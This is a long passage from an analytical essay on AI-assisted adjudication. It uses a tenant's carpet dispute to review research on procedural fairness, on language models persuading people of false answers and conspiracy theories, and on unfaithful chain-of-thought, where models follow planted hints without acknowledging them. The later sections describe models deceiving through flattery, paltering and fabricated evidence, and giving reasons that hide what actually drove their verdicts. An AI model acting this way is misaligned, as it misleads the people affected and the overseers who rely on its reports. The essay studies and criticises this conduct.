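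Later reviews suggest that process matters most to the people who lose. Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld (1996) compared results from 45 groups of people and found that fair procedures made more difference to people's reactions when the outcome was bad. This fits Megarry's advice to think first of the litigant who is going to lose. The outcome still matters a good deal, however. Jason Colquitt and colleagues (2001) combined 183 studies, mostly of workplaces, and found that people's satisfaction with an outcome had a correlation of about 0.6 with how fair they thought the outcome was, and about 0.5 with how fair they thought the procedure was. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.)

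### The Dublin study

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin tested how explanations affect people who lose in AI-assisted decisions. According to the press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (ResponseSource, 2026), 859 UK adults imagined that a court assisted by AI had ruled against them. One group received no explanation, another received an explanation of how the AI worked (a process explanation), and a third received an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation (an outcome explanation).

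Process and outcome explanations both raised trust. On a seven-point scale, cognitive trust, or confidence that the process was reliable, was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Affective trust, a more emotional confidence, rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 with the process explanation and to 4.33 with the outcome explanation. If this scale also ran from 1 to 7, the average participant still leaned towards appealing with either explanation.

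The process explanation worked almost as well as the outcome explanation, even though it described how the software works in general and gave no reason why this particular person should have lost. That is odd if participants were weighing the reasons for the ruling.

The researchers argue that explanations work by signaling respect. Participants' sense of being respected accounted for 61 to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. This figure concerns trust, so it doesn't show that respect caused most of the drop in intended appeals. It also comes from a statistical analysis of participants' ratings. The researchers varied the explanation each of the three groups received, but didn't separately vary how respectful the letters were. Participants who simply liked the explanation may have rated both respect and trust highly.

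The study is probably the one that Brian Barry, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin, presented at a 2025 workshop. His staff page lists a paper called *Explanation matters* on how explanations affect trust in AI-assisted judicial decisions.

The press release describes groups that received different explanations, but mentions no comparison between correct and incorrect rulings. Without one, the study can't show that acceptance went to the rulings that deserved it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an adjudicator orders 100 tenants to pay the $600 they owe, and wrongly orders another 100 to pay $900. Without an explanation, 70 tenants in each group appeal. The operator then tries two letters, one that is merely soothing and one that gives reasons the tenant can check:

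| | Appeals by tenants charged correctly | Appeals by tenants charged too much | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No explanation | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| Soothing letter | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Letter with checkable reasons | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Both letters reduce appeals by 40, but only the letter with checkable reasons helps tenants tell a good decision from a bad one. The Dublin results are consistent with either pattern, and also with a worse one in which the overcharged tenants are the ones who give up.

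The participants also only imagined that they had lost. A real tenant has $600 at stake and knows what the carpet looked like, so they have a stronger motive to object and more facts to support an objection. There is very little evidence about people with real cases. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of how AI performs in the justice system, found no study of how AI-assisted processes in the UK affected the people whose cases went through them.

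### Explanations with no content

If people respond merely to being given an explanation, an empty one might work too. Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz tested this in 1978 by asking people at a university photocopier to let someone else go first. Some people heard only the request, some also heard a real reason, that the person was in a rush, and others heard an empty one, "because I have to make copies". Psychologists call the empty kind placebic.

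When the favour was small, 60% of people agreed when given no reason, 93% when given the empty reason and 94% when given the real one. When the favour was larger, the figures were 24%, 24% and 42%, so the empty reason made no difference. This is somewhat reassuring, since a tenant facing a $600 bill has more at stake than a short wait for a photocopier.

Malin Eiband and colleagues (2019) tested empty explanations in software that recommended meals, and found that they produced about as much trust as real ones. The study had only 30 participants, and they had little to lose from a bad recommendation.

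*Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) reports a much larger German experiment, on decisions that matter more. Its 4,250 participants read official decisions about an asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother applying for a bilingual daycare place, and a student applying for a master's programme. Each participant rated all three cases and saw the same type of explanation in each. Half read decisions signed by a human, and the other half read that the decisions were fully automated.

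In the daycare case, the shortest letter said only that the mother wouldn't get a place. The placebic version added that the allocation followed the "applicable regulations". A third version gave the general criteria, such as capacity and distance from home. The last two applied these criteria to her case. The causal version said that the centres she had chosen were full, and the counterfactual version said that she could have received an offer if she had considered centres further away.

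Participants rated both the decision and the treatment of the applicant on seven-point scales, and the researchers averaged the two. Compared with giving no reasons, each explanation raised the average by this many points:

| Explanation | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---:|---:|
| Placebic | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| General criteria | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Counterfactual | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| Causal | 0.82 | 1.22 |

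The empty sentence produced nearly half the benefit of a causal explanation for human decisions, and about a quarter for automated ones. It does have some content, since it claims that the authority followed its rules. In the university case, it did about as well as the case-specific explanations when a human had signed the decision, and better than the general criteria. Still, participants generally preferred explanations that dealt with the applicant's own situation, which is moderately encouraging for anyone who hopes that people respond to content.

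Participants preferred a specific reason, but they could not check whether the daycare centres were really full, so a false claim that they were would presumably have raised the ratings just as much. This is a particular problem for language models, which can easily produce specific and plausible reasons. The participants were also onlookers, whereas the mother might have phoned the daycare centres to check.

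Ratings of the decision and the treatment correlated at 0.88, so participants barely distinguished between them. If an operator asks tenants whether the $600 is fair, their answers may therefore mostly reflect what they thought of the letter.

The evidence on how to explain a decision is less consistent than Henning and Langenbach's table suggests. Binns and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, compared several styles of explanation for algorithmic decisions. Style made a difference mainly when participants could compare several styles. When they saw only one, differences between the cases obscured the effect of style. A tenant normally receives one letter, so a ranking from people who have read four or five versions may not predict the tenant's reaction. Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022) varied how much information people received about automated loan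 decisions. The amount affected whether people thought they had been adequately informed, and those who thought so tended to trust the system more.

### Reactions to human and AI adjudicators

People generally think a decision is less fair when a machine makes it. In Henning and Langenbach's experiment, automated decisions scored at least 0.47 points lower than human ones when the letter gave no reasons or only abstract ones. The gap shrank to 0.17 with causal explanations and 0.21 with counterfactual ones, and it almost disappeared in the university case. Case-specific explanations raised scores more for automated decisions than for human ones, so developers have a strong incentive to provide them, whether or not they are accurate.

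In two experiments, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found a similar gap for court judges (*Having Your Day in Robot Court*). The gap shrank when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and when its decisions were easier to interpret, and the researchers thought the two changes together might eliminate it.

Chen and colleagues' explanation for the gap is harder to reconcile with Lind and Tyler's emphasis on respect. People's preference for human judges seemed to come more from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than from doubts about whether litigants could speak or be understood. This doesn't contradict the Dublin result, which concerned why an explanation raises trust in an AI-assisted ruling, not why people prefer human judges. But if Chen and colleagues are right, some of the resistance to AI adjudicators is a judgement about their competence, and a good record of correct decisions ought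 to reduce it more than a courteous letter would.

### Is acceptance a benefit or a form of pacification?

A tenant who loses but feels fairly treated is better off than one who loses and feels despised, and some philosophers think fair treatment has value beyond the feeling. Morin-Martel, writing about machine learning in bail decisions, discusses relational theories, which hold that a fair legal procedure is valuable in itself because of how it treats the people subject to it. On this view, an adjudicator that answers the tenant's points has done something right even if the tenant never reads the letter. Acceptance also has practical benefits. It presumably spared Megarry's businessman a hopeless appeal and his landlord the cost of defending it.

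The same findings suggest that people who care about being treated fairly can be manipulated by authorities that only appear fair. For this reason, the legal scholar and psychologist Robert MacCoun called procedural fairness a "double-edged sword" in the title of a 2005 review. Suppose the adjudicator wrongly orders the full $900 but warmly thanks the tenant for their patience and helpful photographs. A tenant who would have appealed against a curt order may now pay. English courts require reasons partly so that losers can work out whether to appeal, but this letter makes that harder. The operator may not intend this. Appeals are expensive, and an operator who tests several letters and keeps the one that leads to the fewest appeals will tend to select whatever pacifies people.

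A defender of respectful letters can reply that anger is a bad way of finding errors. In the invented figures above, overcharged tenants file half of the appeals whether tenants get no explanation or a soothing letter. The soothing letter prevents 20 needless appeals but leaves 20 more wrong orders unchallenged. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what an appeal costs and how much harm a wrong order does. It might be tolerable for a $300 overcharge, but it clearly wouldn't be for a wrongful eviction. The letter with checkable reasons prevents 40 needless appeals and no justified ones.

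The defender can also say that a letter isn't respectful if it talks someone out of a justified appeal. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, examine why litigants should be able to contest a court's use of AI. They find that letting litigants contest a decision helps to correct errors and respects their dignity, either as rational agents or as members of a community. If so, respecting the tenant includes showing them where the decision could be wrong, and a letter that thanks them for their photographs but leaves out the carpet's age only makes them feel respected.

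This answer defends respectful treatment well, but it doesn't make acceptance a good measure of reasoning. Questionnaires measure whether people feel respected and appeal counts measure whether they gave up, but neither measures whether the letter gave them a fair chance to object. The honest letter in the carpet case ended by telling the tenant that a receipt or photograph showing an older carpet would reduce the bill. That sentence treats the tenant as someone who might be right. It will probably also lead a few more people to challenge the decision, so an operator who scored letters by how few tenants appealed would have a reason to delete it.

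## Whether the losing party's assent is evidence of correctness

A polite letter can persuade a tenant to accept a wrong order, but acceptance might still be evidence that an order is right. If tenants object to wrong orders even slightly more often than to right ones, each tenant who comes to believe the verdict gives an operator slightly more reason to think it is right.

The argument for relying on the tenant's assent is that they want to keep the $600, so they will look for mistakes in the justification. They lived with the carpet and know things about it that the adjudicator doesn't. They should therefore be less likely to accept a wrong order than a right one, which makes their assent evidence of correctness. The landlord may know just as much but has little reason to look for faults in a favourable award, so the landlord's assent is much weaker evidence.

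### The calculation

Suppose, with invented figures, that an adjudicator makes 1,000 orders against tenants and gets 800 of them right. Tenants assent to 40% of the right orders and 10% of the wrong ones:

| | Right orders | Wrong orders | Share that are right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tenant assents | 320 | 20 | 94% |
| Tenant refuses | 480 | 180 | 73% |

Before hearing from the tenant, the operator could be 80% confident in an order. Assent raises this to about 94%, and refusal lowers it to about 73%. Most orders tenants refuse are still right, so a refusal is a reason to check an order but not enough to overturn it.

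The general formula is Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after assent = odds before × (assent rate for right orders ÷ assent rate for wrong orders)

Before assent, the odds that the order is right are 4 to 1, or 80%. The ratio of the two assent rates is 40 ÷ 10, or 4, so assent raises the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%. If landlords assent to 98% of right orders and 95% of wrong ones, the ratio is only 1.03, and the operator's confidence stays at about 80%. A landlord's objection to winning would be more informative, but it would occur in only 26 cases out of 1,000.

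The strength of a tenant's assent as evidence depends on the ratio between the rates at which tenants assent to right orders and to wrong ones. If tenants assented to just 4% of right orders and 1% of wrong ones, their assent would still raise the operator's confidence to 94%, though the operator would rarely get it. Making the adjudicator more persuasive can weaken this evidence. Suppose the operator adds a reassuring paragraph that wins over another 30 tenants in every 100, whether the order is right or wrong. The rates rise to 70% and 40%, and the number of tenants who assent nearly doubles, from 340 to 640. But the ratio drops from 4 to 1.75, and an order that a tenant assents to is now right only 88% of the time.

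### The motive to find fault

People look harder for faults in conclusions they dislike, but not always fairly. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Both groups found the study that agreed with them more convincing and criticised the methods of the other. A tenant will probably read the adjudicator's letter in much the same way.

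This weakens the argument less than it seems to. A tenant who is hard to please refuses more right orders and more wrong ones, which can leave the ratio of right to wrong among the accepted orders unchanged. The ratio collapses only if tenants stop responding to the quality of the reasons, and some evidence suggests that dislike makes people respond to it more. Peter Ditto and colleagues (1998) found that people pay closer attention to the quality of information when it is unwelcome. In one of their experiments, male students read a woman's evaluation of them. When the evaluation was unfavourable, they took more account of whether she had been free to write what she thought.

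A theory by the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber would explain this. They think human reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people. On their view, people are lazy and one-sided when they make their own case, because the other side will point out the weaknesses, but fairly demanding when someone else tries to convince them. Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues tested this in 2016 by asking people to justify their answers to logic problems, then showing them one of their own arguments as if another participant had written it. Among those who didn't notice the trick, more than half rejected the argument, and they were more likely to reject it when it supported a wrong answer.

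If Mercier and Sperber are right, people are quite good at assessing an argument like the adjudicator's for the $600 order, but bad at composing a reply about how worn the carpet was, because almost any excuse will seem good enough to them. We should therefore expect a tenant's refusal to be weaker evidence than their assent, as it is in the invented figures.

A strong motive to resist evidence doesn't seem to make people immune to it, either. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) had an AI system talk to Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 US election. Across two experiments with 1,802 people, the conversations reduced participants' confidence in this belief more than simply telling them they were wrong did. The strongest believers' confidence fell the most, though it also had the furthest to fall. The participants had political loyalties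 at stake, which may be harder to give up than $600.

A tenant can also refuse for reasons unrelated to the argument. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they saw it as politically biased. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, De Wynter and Yuan (2025) found in a small set of debates that people were more critical of the arguments when they knew or suspected that the arguments came from an AI. A tenant who distrusts all software will refuse right and wrong orders alike, so the operator learns almost nothing from their refusal.

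Assent could have the same problem if people deferred to the machine. Two studies of conversations with AI about conspiracy theories suggest that deference isn't the main reason people assent in them. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations reduced belief even when people thought the AI was human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots succeed despite being seen as AI. So people were probably responding to what the chatbot told them, whether or not it was true.

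### What the losing party knows

The tenant's other advantage is knowledge, but it covers only part of the case. They may remember that the carpet already had bald patches when they moved in, and so find it odd to read in the letter that it is three years old. They are unlikely to know how long such carpets last. Suppose the right figure is six years and the adjudicator uses nine. The tenant should owe half of $900, or $450, but the adjudicator charges them $150 too much. They could not detect this error from their memory of the flat, so they are about as likely to assent to the wrong sum as to the right one.

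So the ratio is probably high for mistakes about the tenant's own circumstances and close to 1 for mistakes about rules, prices and average lifetimes. Asking more tenants wouldn't fix this. If a thousand tenants in similar disputes accept the nine-year figure, they may all be doing so out of the same ignorance.

Assent also adds less evidence once the tenant has told the adjudicator everything they know. If the adjudicator has already considered the tenant's photographs, the tenant's later agreement mostly repeats that evidence. Assent adds new evidence when the tenant first learns from the letter that the carpet's age matters, then searches for a receipt and finds none that helps.

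### Four experiments with known answers

To measure the ratio, researchers need cases in which they know the right answer and the persuader sometimes argues for the wrong one. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with such cases. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone drops a rock from a floating canoe into the pool (it falls). The questions were hard enough that participants got about half wrong.

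Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In most of the experiments the advisor was a language model. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. It was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations, which gave it a track record. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant.

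In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation. On the fifth question, which they had felt unsure about, GPT-4.5 persuaded 95% of students if it had been right on all four earlier questions, 80% if it had been right on half of them, and 61% if it had been wrong on all four. Students did learn from its record, but most still followed it after it had misled them four times in a row. The model was no more persuasive when its final answer was true (76%) than when it was false (82%), and the difference could easily be chance.

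The second experiment, with 128 students, was the same except that nobody learned the correct answers. The advisor now persuaded about 90% of people whether it had been right or wrong before.

The third experiment made persuasion harder. The fifth question was now the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the advisor always argued for a false answer against someone who was, on average, 95% sure of the true one. Among students who got no feedback, 48% gave up their correct answer when the advisor had always been wrong until then, and 38% did when it had always been right, a difference that could be due to chance. With feedback, the figures were 21% and 67%. Some of the 420 students saw only a one-line hint naming an answer, which was much less persuasive than a conversation.

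A tenant usually deals with the adjudicator once, and nobody tells them afterwards whether the order was right, so they are in the same position as the students without feedback.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with other participants acting as advisors. On the last question, GPT-5 persuaded 78% of people when it argued for the truth and 63% when it argued for a falsehood. The human advisors persuaded 65% and 33%, respectively. The gap between truth and falsehood was clear for the human advisors but on the edge of statistical significance for GPT-5.

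Jones and colleagues then combined the experiments, using only conversations in which the advisor's record couldn't distort the comparison. AI advisors persuaded 81% of people when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood. The difference was larger in the very first conversation, before the advisor had any record. The table applies Bayes' rule to these figures, on the invented assumption that 80% of verdicts are right:

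| | Assent when right | Assent when wrong | Chance of being right after assent | Chance of being right after refusal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Invented tenants | 40% | 10% | 94% | 73% |
| AI advisors, first and last conversations | 81% | 71% | 82% | 72% |
| AI advisors, first conversation only | 82% | 60% | 85% | 64% |
| GPT-5, last conversation | 78% | 63% | 83% | 70% |
| Human advisors, last conversation | 65% | 33% | 89% | 68% |

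At these rates, a person's agreement with an AI system is very weak evidence of whether the system is right. Refusal is more informative, because so many participants agreed with whatever the advisor told them that refusals were unusual. This is the reverse of the pattern for the invented tenants.

The comparison with human advisors suggests why court judges might have had more confidence in the losing party's reaction. People were bad at defending false answers, especially when they knew better. When human advisors had to argue against the answer they had given, they succeeded 74% of the time if the assigned answer was true and 26% if it was false. AI models also had difficulty at times. They abandoned false answers in 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend one, and about half the time on a puzzle about a sourdough starter whose wrong answer was especially hard to defend. GPT-5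 never did so in 702 conversations, although the researchers had by then removed the sourdough puzzle and some other difficult ones. If a persuader can make a good case for any answer, a good case is only weak evidence that the answer is correct.

The advantage of true arguments over false ones depended heavily on how confident people were in their first answer. For someone who was 50% sure, the researchers' statistical model predicts almost no difference in how often true and false arguments succeed. For someone who was 90% sure, it predicts that a true argument succeeds 77% of the time and a false one 60%. The gap widened almost entirely because people who were right became harder to mislead as their confidence rose, while people who were confidently wrong remained fairly easy to correct.

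This is better news for the losing-party criterion, because many losing parties are confident. A tenant who remembers the bald patches resembles a participant who is sure of the right answer. But confidence was a poor guide to the truth in these experiments. Participants who were at least 90% sure were wrong 45% of the time. Claiming expertise in a subject didn't help either. People who enjoyed effortful thinking were harder to persuade, by about 4 percentage points for a typical difference between people on that trait.

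These rates may not apply directly to tenants. The participants earned nothing for being right, and few people have strong feelings about a question involving a rock in a canoe. The model's false answers were also deliberate, whereas an adjudicator that gets the carpet's age wrong has normally made an honest mistake, which could make its letter more or less convincing. The missing incentive may not matter much, however. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), quiz-takers could earn a reward, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them towards right or wrong answers. It was more persuasive in both directions than human persuaders who also had an incentive, and the quiz-takers' accuracy fell when it argued for wrong answers.

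### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

The most encouraging evidence about AI persuasion comes from a study of people who believed conspiracy theories, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Participants described their theory and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo answered that evidence point by point. The analysis covered 2,044 believers, according to the data archive that the researchers corrected in September 2026. Belief fell by about 20%. The effect lasted at least two months and also appeared among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

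The correction followed an expression of concern from *Science*, which had published the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The researchers told the journal that the corrected results matched the originals in direction and statistical significance and were similar in size.

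The experiment shows that good reasons can persuade people of something they don't want to believe. It can't show that their assent is evidence of correctness, because the AI argued only for the truth. That would require comparing how often people assent to right verdicts with how often they assent to wrong ones, and the second rate has to come from an AI that argues for something false.

In four experiments reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued either for it or against it. Fact-checking classified 91% of the theories as false. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safety training. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief rose 13.6 points when the model promoted the theory and fell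 12.1 points when it argued against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o did about as well in both directions. On average, then, people resisted the false case no better than the true one.

One difference favoured the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. If verdicts worked the same way, a tenant's move from fury to full agreement would be better evidence of a correct verdict than a small shift would. But participants started at about 55, so they had less room to move up than down, which may explain some of the gap.

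The third experiment is more useful to anyone designing an adjudicator. The researchers told GPT-4o to persuade people using only accurate information. It still reduced belief in conspiracy theories about as well when it argued against them, by 11 points, but raised belief by only 4.6 points when it argued for them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the model didn't, and it often argued against the theory once it began setting out the facts. Patricia Wald described something similar among her fellow judges, who sometimes changed their result because they couldn't write an opinion that justified it.

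So the ratio depends on the persuader's honesty as well as the listener's judgement. The participants in the third experiment were presumably no more perceptive than those in the first two, but they were harder to mislead because the model used fewer false claims. A developer can't count on every model to limit its own false claims. In the fourth experiment, the researchers allowed four leading models of the time to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories or argued against them. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 promoted them effectively, and between 41% and 89% of their claims in those conversations were false.

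When a second conversation corrected the false claims, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. They could apparently use the truth, but someone else had to supply it. Valdemar Danry and colleagues (2024) found a similar limit in an experiment on news headlines with 1,192 people. An AI system that gave deceptive explanations for its wrong labels misled people more than one that gave the wrong labels alone, but logically invalid explanations were less convincing. People seem better at noticing that a conclusion doesn't follow than at noticing that a premise is false. For example, a tenant can check that six ninths of $900 is $600, but usually can't check whether nine is the right number to divide by.

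### Ways to win assent without better reasons

An adjudicator can make the losing party more likely to accept an order, right or wrong, without lying. The best-documented method is to make many claims. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue with 76,977 people in the UK about political issues, using one of eight strategies. Packing the conversation with facts and evidence worked best, and was 27% more persuasive than a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's own views and experiences, both did worse than the plain instruction.

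People respond to evidence more than to psychological tricks, which is somewhat reassuring, but the evidence became less accurate as there was more of it. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, compared with 78% under the other strategies. The false claims were probably a by-product, since telling a model to make things up didn't make it significantly more persuasive. An adjudicator may therefore lose little persuasiveness by being honest. But an operator who chooses letters by how many tenants they persuade could easily end up with longer and less accurate ones, even before using assent to train the model.

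In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when they compared AI systems with professional canvassers and elite debaters. The AI systems made about 37 factual claims per conversation and were more persuasive than every group of humans. When the researchers restricted an AI to writing as slowly and briefly as a debater, it made about 12 claims and lost its advantage over the debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how much of the information was inaccurate.

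Among people who began on the opposite side, 48% ended up supporting the AI's position, compared with 24–34% for the human persuaders. These people are the closest the study has to losing parties, although they had nothing at stake. Policy questions also have no agreed right answers, so the results can't be used to compare assent to right and wrong verdicts. They do suggest that a letter with thirty facts about carpet fibres and replacement costs would persuade more tenants than the short honest one. The tenant would also have to check each added fact.

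The persuasive effect may be smaller for a letter than for a conversation. In the 2025 experiments, talking to a model was 41–52% more persuasive than reading a message from one. The effect also fades. In a follow-up five to ten months after the 2026 conversations, it had dropped from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. An operator who asks tenants for their opinion on the day the letter arrives may therefore record a belief that many of them will later abandon.

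Flattery may also win the losing party's assent. Jones and colleagues had a language model classify the advisors' tactics in each conversation, and flattery was the one most strongly associated with success. If an AI advisor flattered the participant in its first message, the odds of persuading them were about two and a half times as high. But the researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so advisors may have flattered people who already seemed to be coming round. Taking account of the person's opening message can only partly rule this out. An adjudicator could easily try flattery by praising how well the tenant looked after the rest of the flat.

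Phrases that acknowledged the other person's view, such as "I get why you'd think that", were associated with failure, but the association disappeared once the researchers accounted for the other tactics. Advisors probably used such phrases when they met resistance. Models also used them more often when defending false answers. The honest letter also begins by telling the tenant that they are partly right, but its concession differs from these phrases because it takes $300 off the bill.

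It is less clear whether sounding certain helps. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* suggests that Claude may have persuaded people by expressing more conviction than the humans did. But in the 2026 experiments, AI systems used fewer emphatic words than human persuaders and were still more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one percentage point in the 2025 experiments, so an adjudicator would probably gain little from knowing the tenant's age, politics and religion.

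Selective truth is the hardest method to guard against. Even when Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, it still raised belief in conspiracy theories a little by emphasising suggestive facts and leaving out the context, which the researchers call paltering. An adjudicator that wrongly orders the tenant to pay the full $900 could write that the tenant ruined the carpet, that a new one costs $900 and that the landlord now has to buy one. A fact-checker would pass every sentence because each is true. But the letter omits that the carpet was three years old, and a tenant who has never heard of depreciation may not realise that its age matters.

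## Whether the reasons given are the real reasons

An adjudicator's letter can describe the carpet accurately and completely but still mislead the tenant about how the adjudicator reached the verdict. Suppose the landlord's statement was calm and well organised, while the tenant's was angry and full of spelling mistakes. The adjudicator orders the tenant to pay $600 and explains that the carpet had six of its nine years left. Nine years is the right figure, and the tenant agrees after some thought. Somebody then runs the same case again with the tones swapped. This time the adjudicator decides that such carpets last only six years and orders $450. Only the tone changed, so it must have made the difference, but neither letter mentions it.

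The $600 verdict is correct and its justification is persuasive, but the justification isn't faithful. This tenant has lost nothing, because they owed $600. But an adjudicator that believes whoever writes calmly will sooner or later overcharge another tenant who writes badly.

### Explanation and justification

An explanation of a verdict describes what produced it, while a justification gives reasons to think it is right. "The landlord sounded more reliable" would be a good explanation of the $600 but would not justify it. The depreciation sum is a good justification, but it leaves out the main thing that produced the verdict.

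A justification is faithful if it is also a true explanation. The usual definition comes from the computer scientists Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, who wrote that a faithful account "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". This requires that changing the stated reasons would have changed the verdict, and that the model left out nothing else that mattered. The adjudicator may have used the nine years to calculate the $600, but it left out why it chose nine.

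Most research on explainable AI deals with explanations, such as which inputs influenced a model most. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2026) argue that the people a decision affects also need to know why it is right. They cite the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, who points out that people rarely care about the exact mental process behind a human decision either. They mostly want to know whether the decision is defensible.

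Kolářová and Schmude use "justification" for the norms and values behind the use of a system, as distinct from text that a model generates to rationalise a single decision. One of their examples is software that Austria's employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' chances of finding work. Their sample justification lists the ethical principles behind the system, and they suggest adding a second sheet on whether the system met those principles in practice. For the carpet adjudicator, the principle might be that tenants pay only for the use they destroyed, and the second sheet would have to include what happens when someone swaps the tones.

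### How researchers test faithfulness

Swapping the tones is a small version of the standard test. Researchers usually run it on multiple-choice questions:

1. They ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. They ask again, adding a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. If the model switches to that answer, they conclude that the hint influenced it.
4. They read the model's stated reasons and check whether it acknowledged the hint.

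The result is a simple fraction:

faithfulness rate = influenced answers that acknowledge the hint ÷ all influenced answers

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that they planted cues, such as an answer attributed to an authority figure, and found that models followed the cues without mentioning them.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested instead whether the stated reasoning affected the answer. They had a large language model reason step by step through eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They then cut the reasoning short after each sentence and asked for the answer, or changed one step and let the model continue. In one question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. Asked what percentage of the population own at least four,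 the model correctly worked out 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't on the list of options, and switched its answer to 4.67%, so it was clearly using its written reasoning.

The model's stated reasoning didn't always affect its answer. On algebra problems, the reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time, but on three sets of school science questions it did so less than 10% of the time. The low rate isn't necessarily a bad sign, since the model got 96% of the easiest science questions right with or without reasoning. Lanham and colleagues also note that reasons composed after the fact can still be accurate. More worryingly, larger and more capable models gave less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks.

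An operator could test the adjudicator in the same way by changing nine years to six in its reasoning trace. If it then orders $450, it was using the calculation, but if it still orders $600, the calculation didn't affect the order.

### Results for reasoning models

Developers have since trained models to write long reasoning traces before they answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of these models in 2025 with six kinds of hint. By Young's account, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so a tenant shouldn't take a long explanation as a sign of candour.

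Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download. In 35,856 attempts with a hint, the models switched to the suggested wrong answer 10,276 times, and they acknowledged the hint in about 70% of those traces. The rate ranged from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little to do with model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75%, compared with 39% in the earlier study. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, which suggests that any single figure is hard to interpret without the details of the test.

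The models acknowledged 79% of hints that supposedly came from a stolen answer key, but only 54% of those that gave a Stanford professor's opinion and 36% of those that told the model it had chosen the same answer before. The landlord's tone is more like social pressure than a stolen answer key, although none of the hints relied on tone alone.

The acknowledgement rate for the professor's opinion also depends heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. The 54% comes from another AI model, which looked for signs that the trace relied on the hint. A second method accepted any mention of the professor's belief and gave 97%. Models apparently often mentioned the professor and then presented the answer as their own conclusion. An adjudicator could similarly remark that the landlord's account is clear and detailed, then calculate depreciation as if the remark had no bearing on the figure.

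A tenant normally sees only the final letter, not the trace. Young searched both parts of the models' output for words connected with the hints, a rougher method than the one behind the main results:

| Model | Hint acknowledged in trace | Hint acknowledged in final answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 98% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99% | 80% |
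| Average of all 12 | 88% | 29% |

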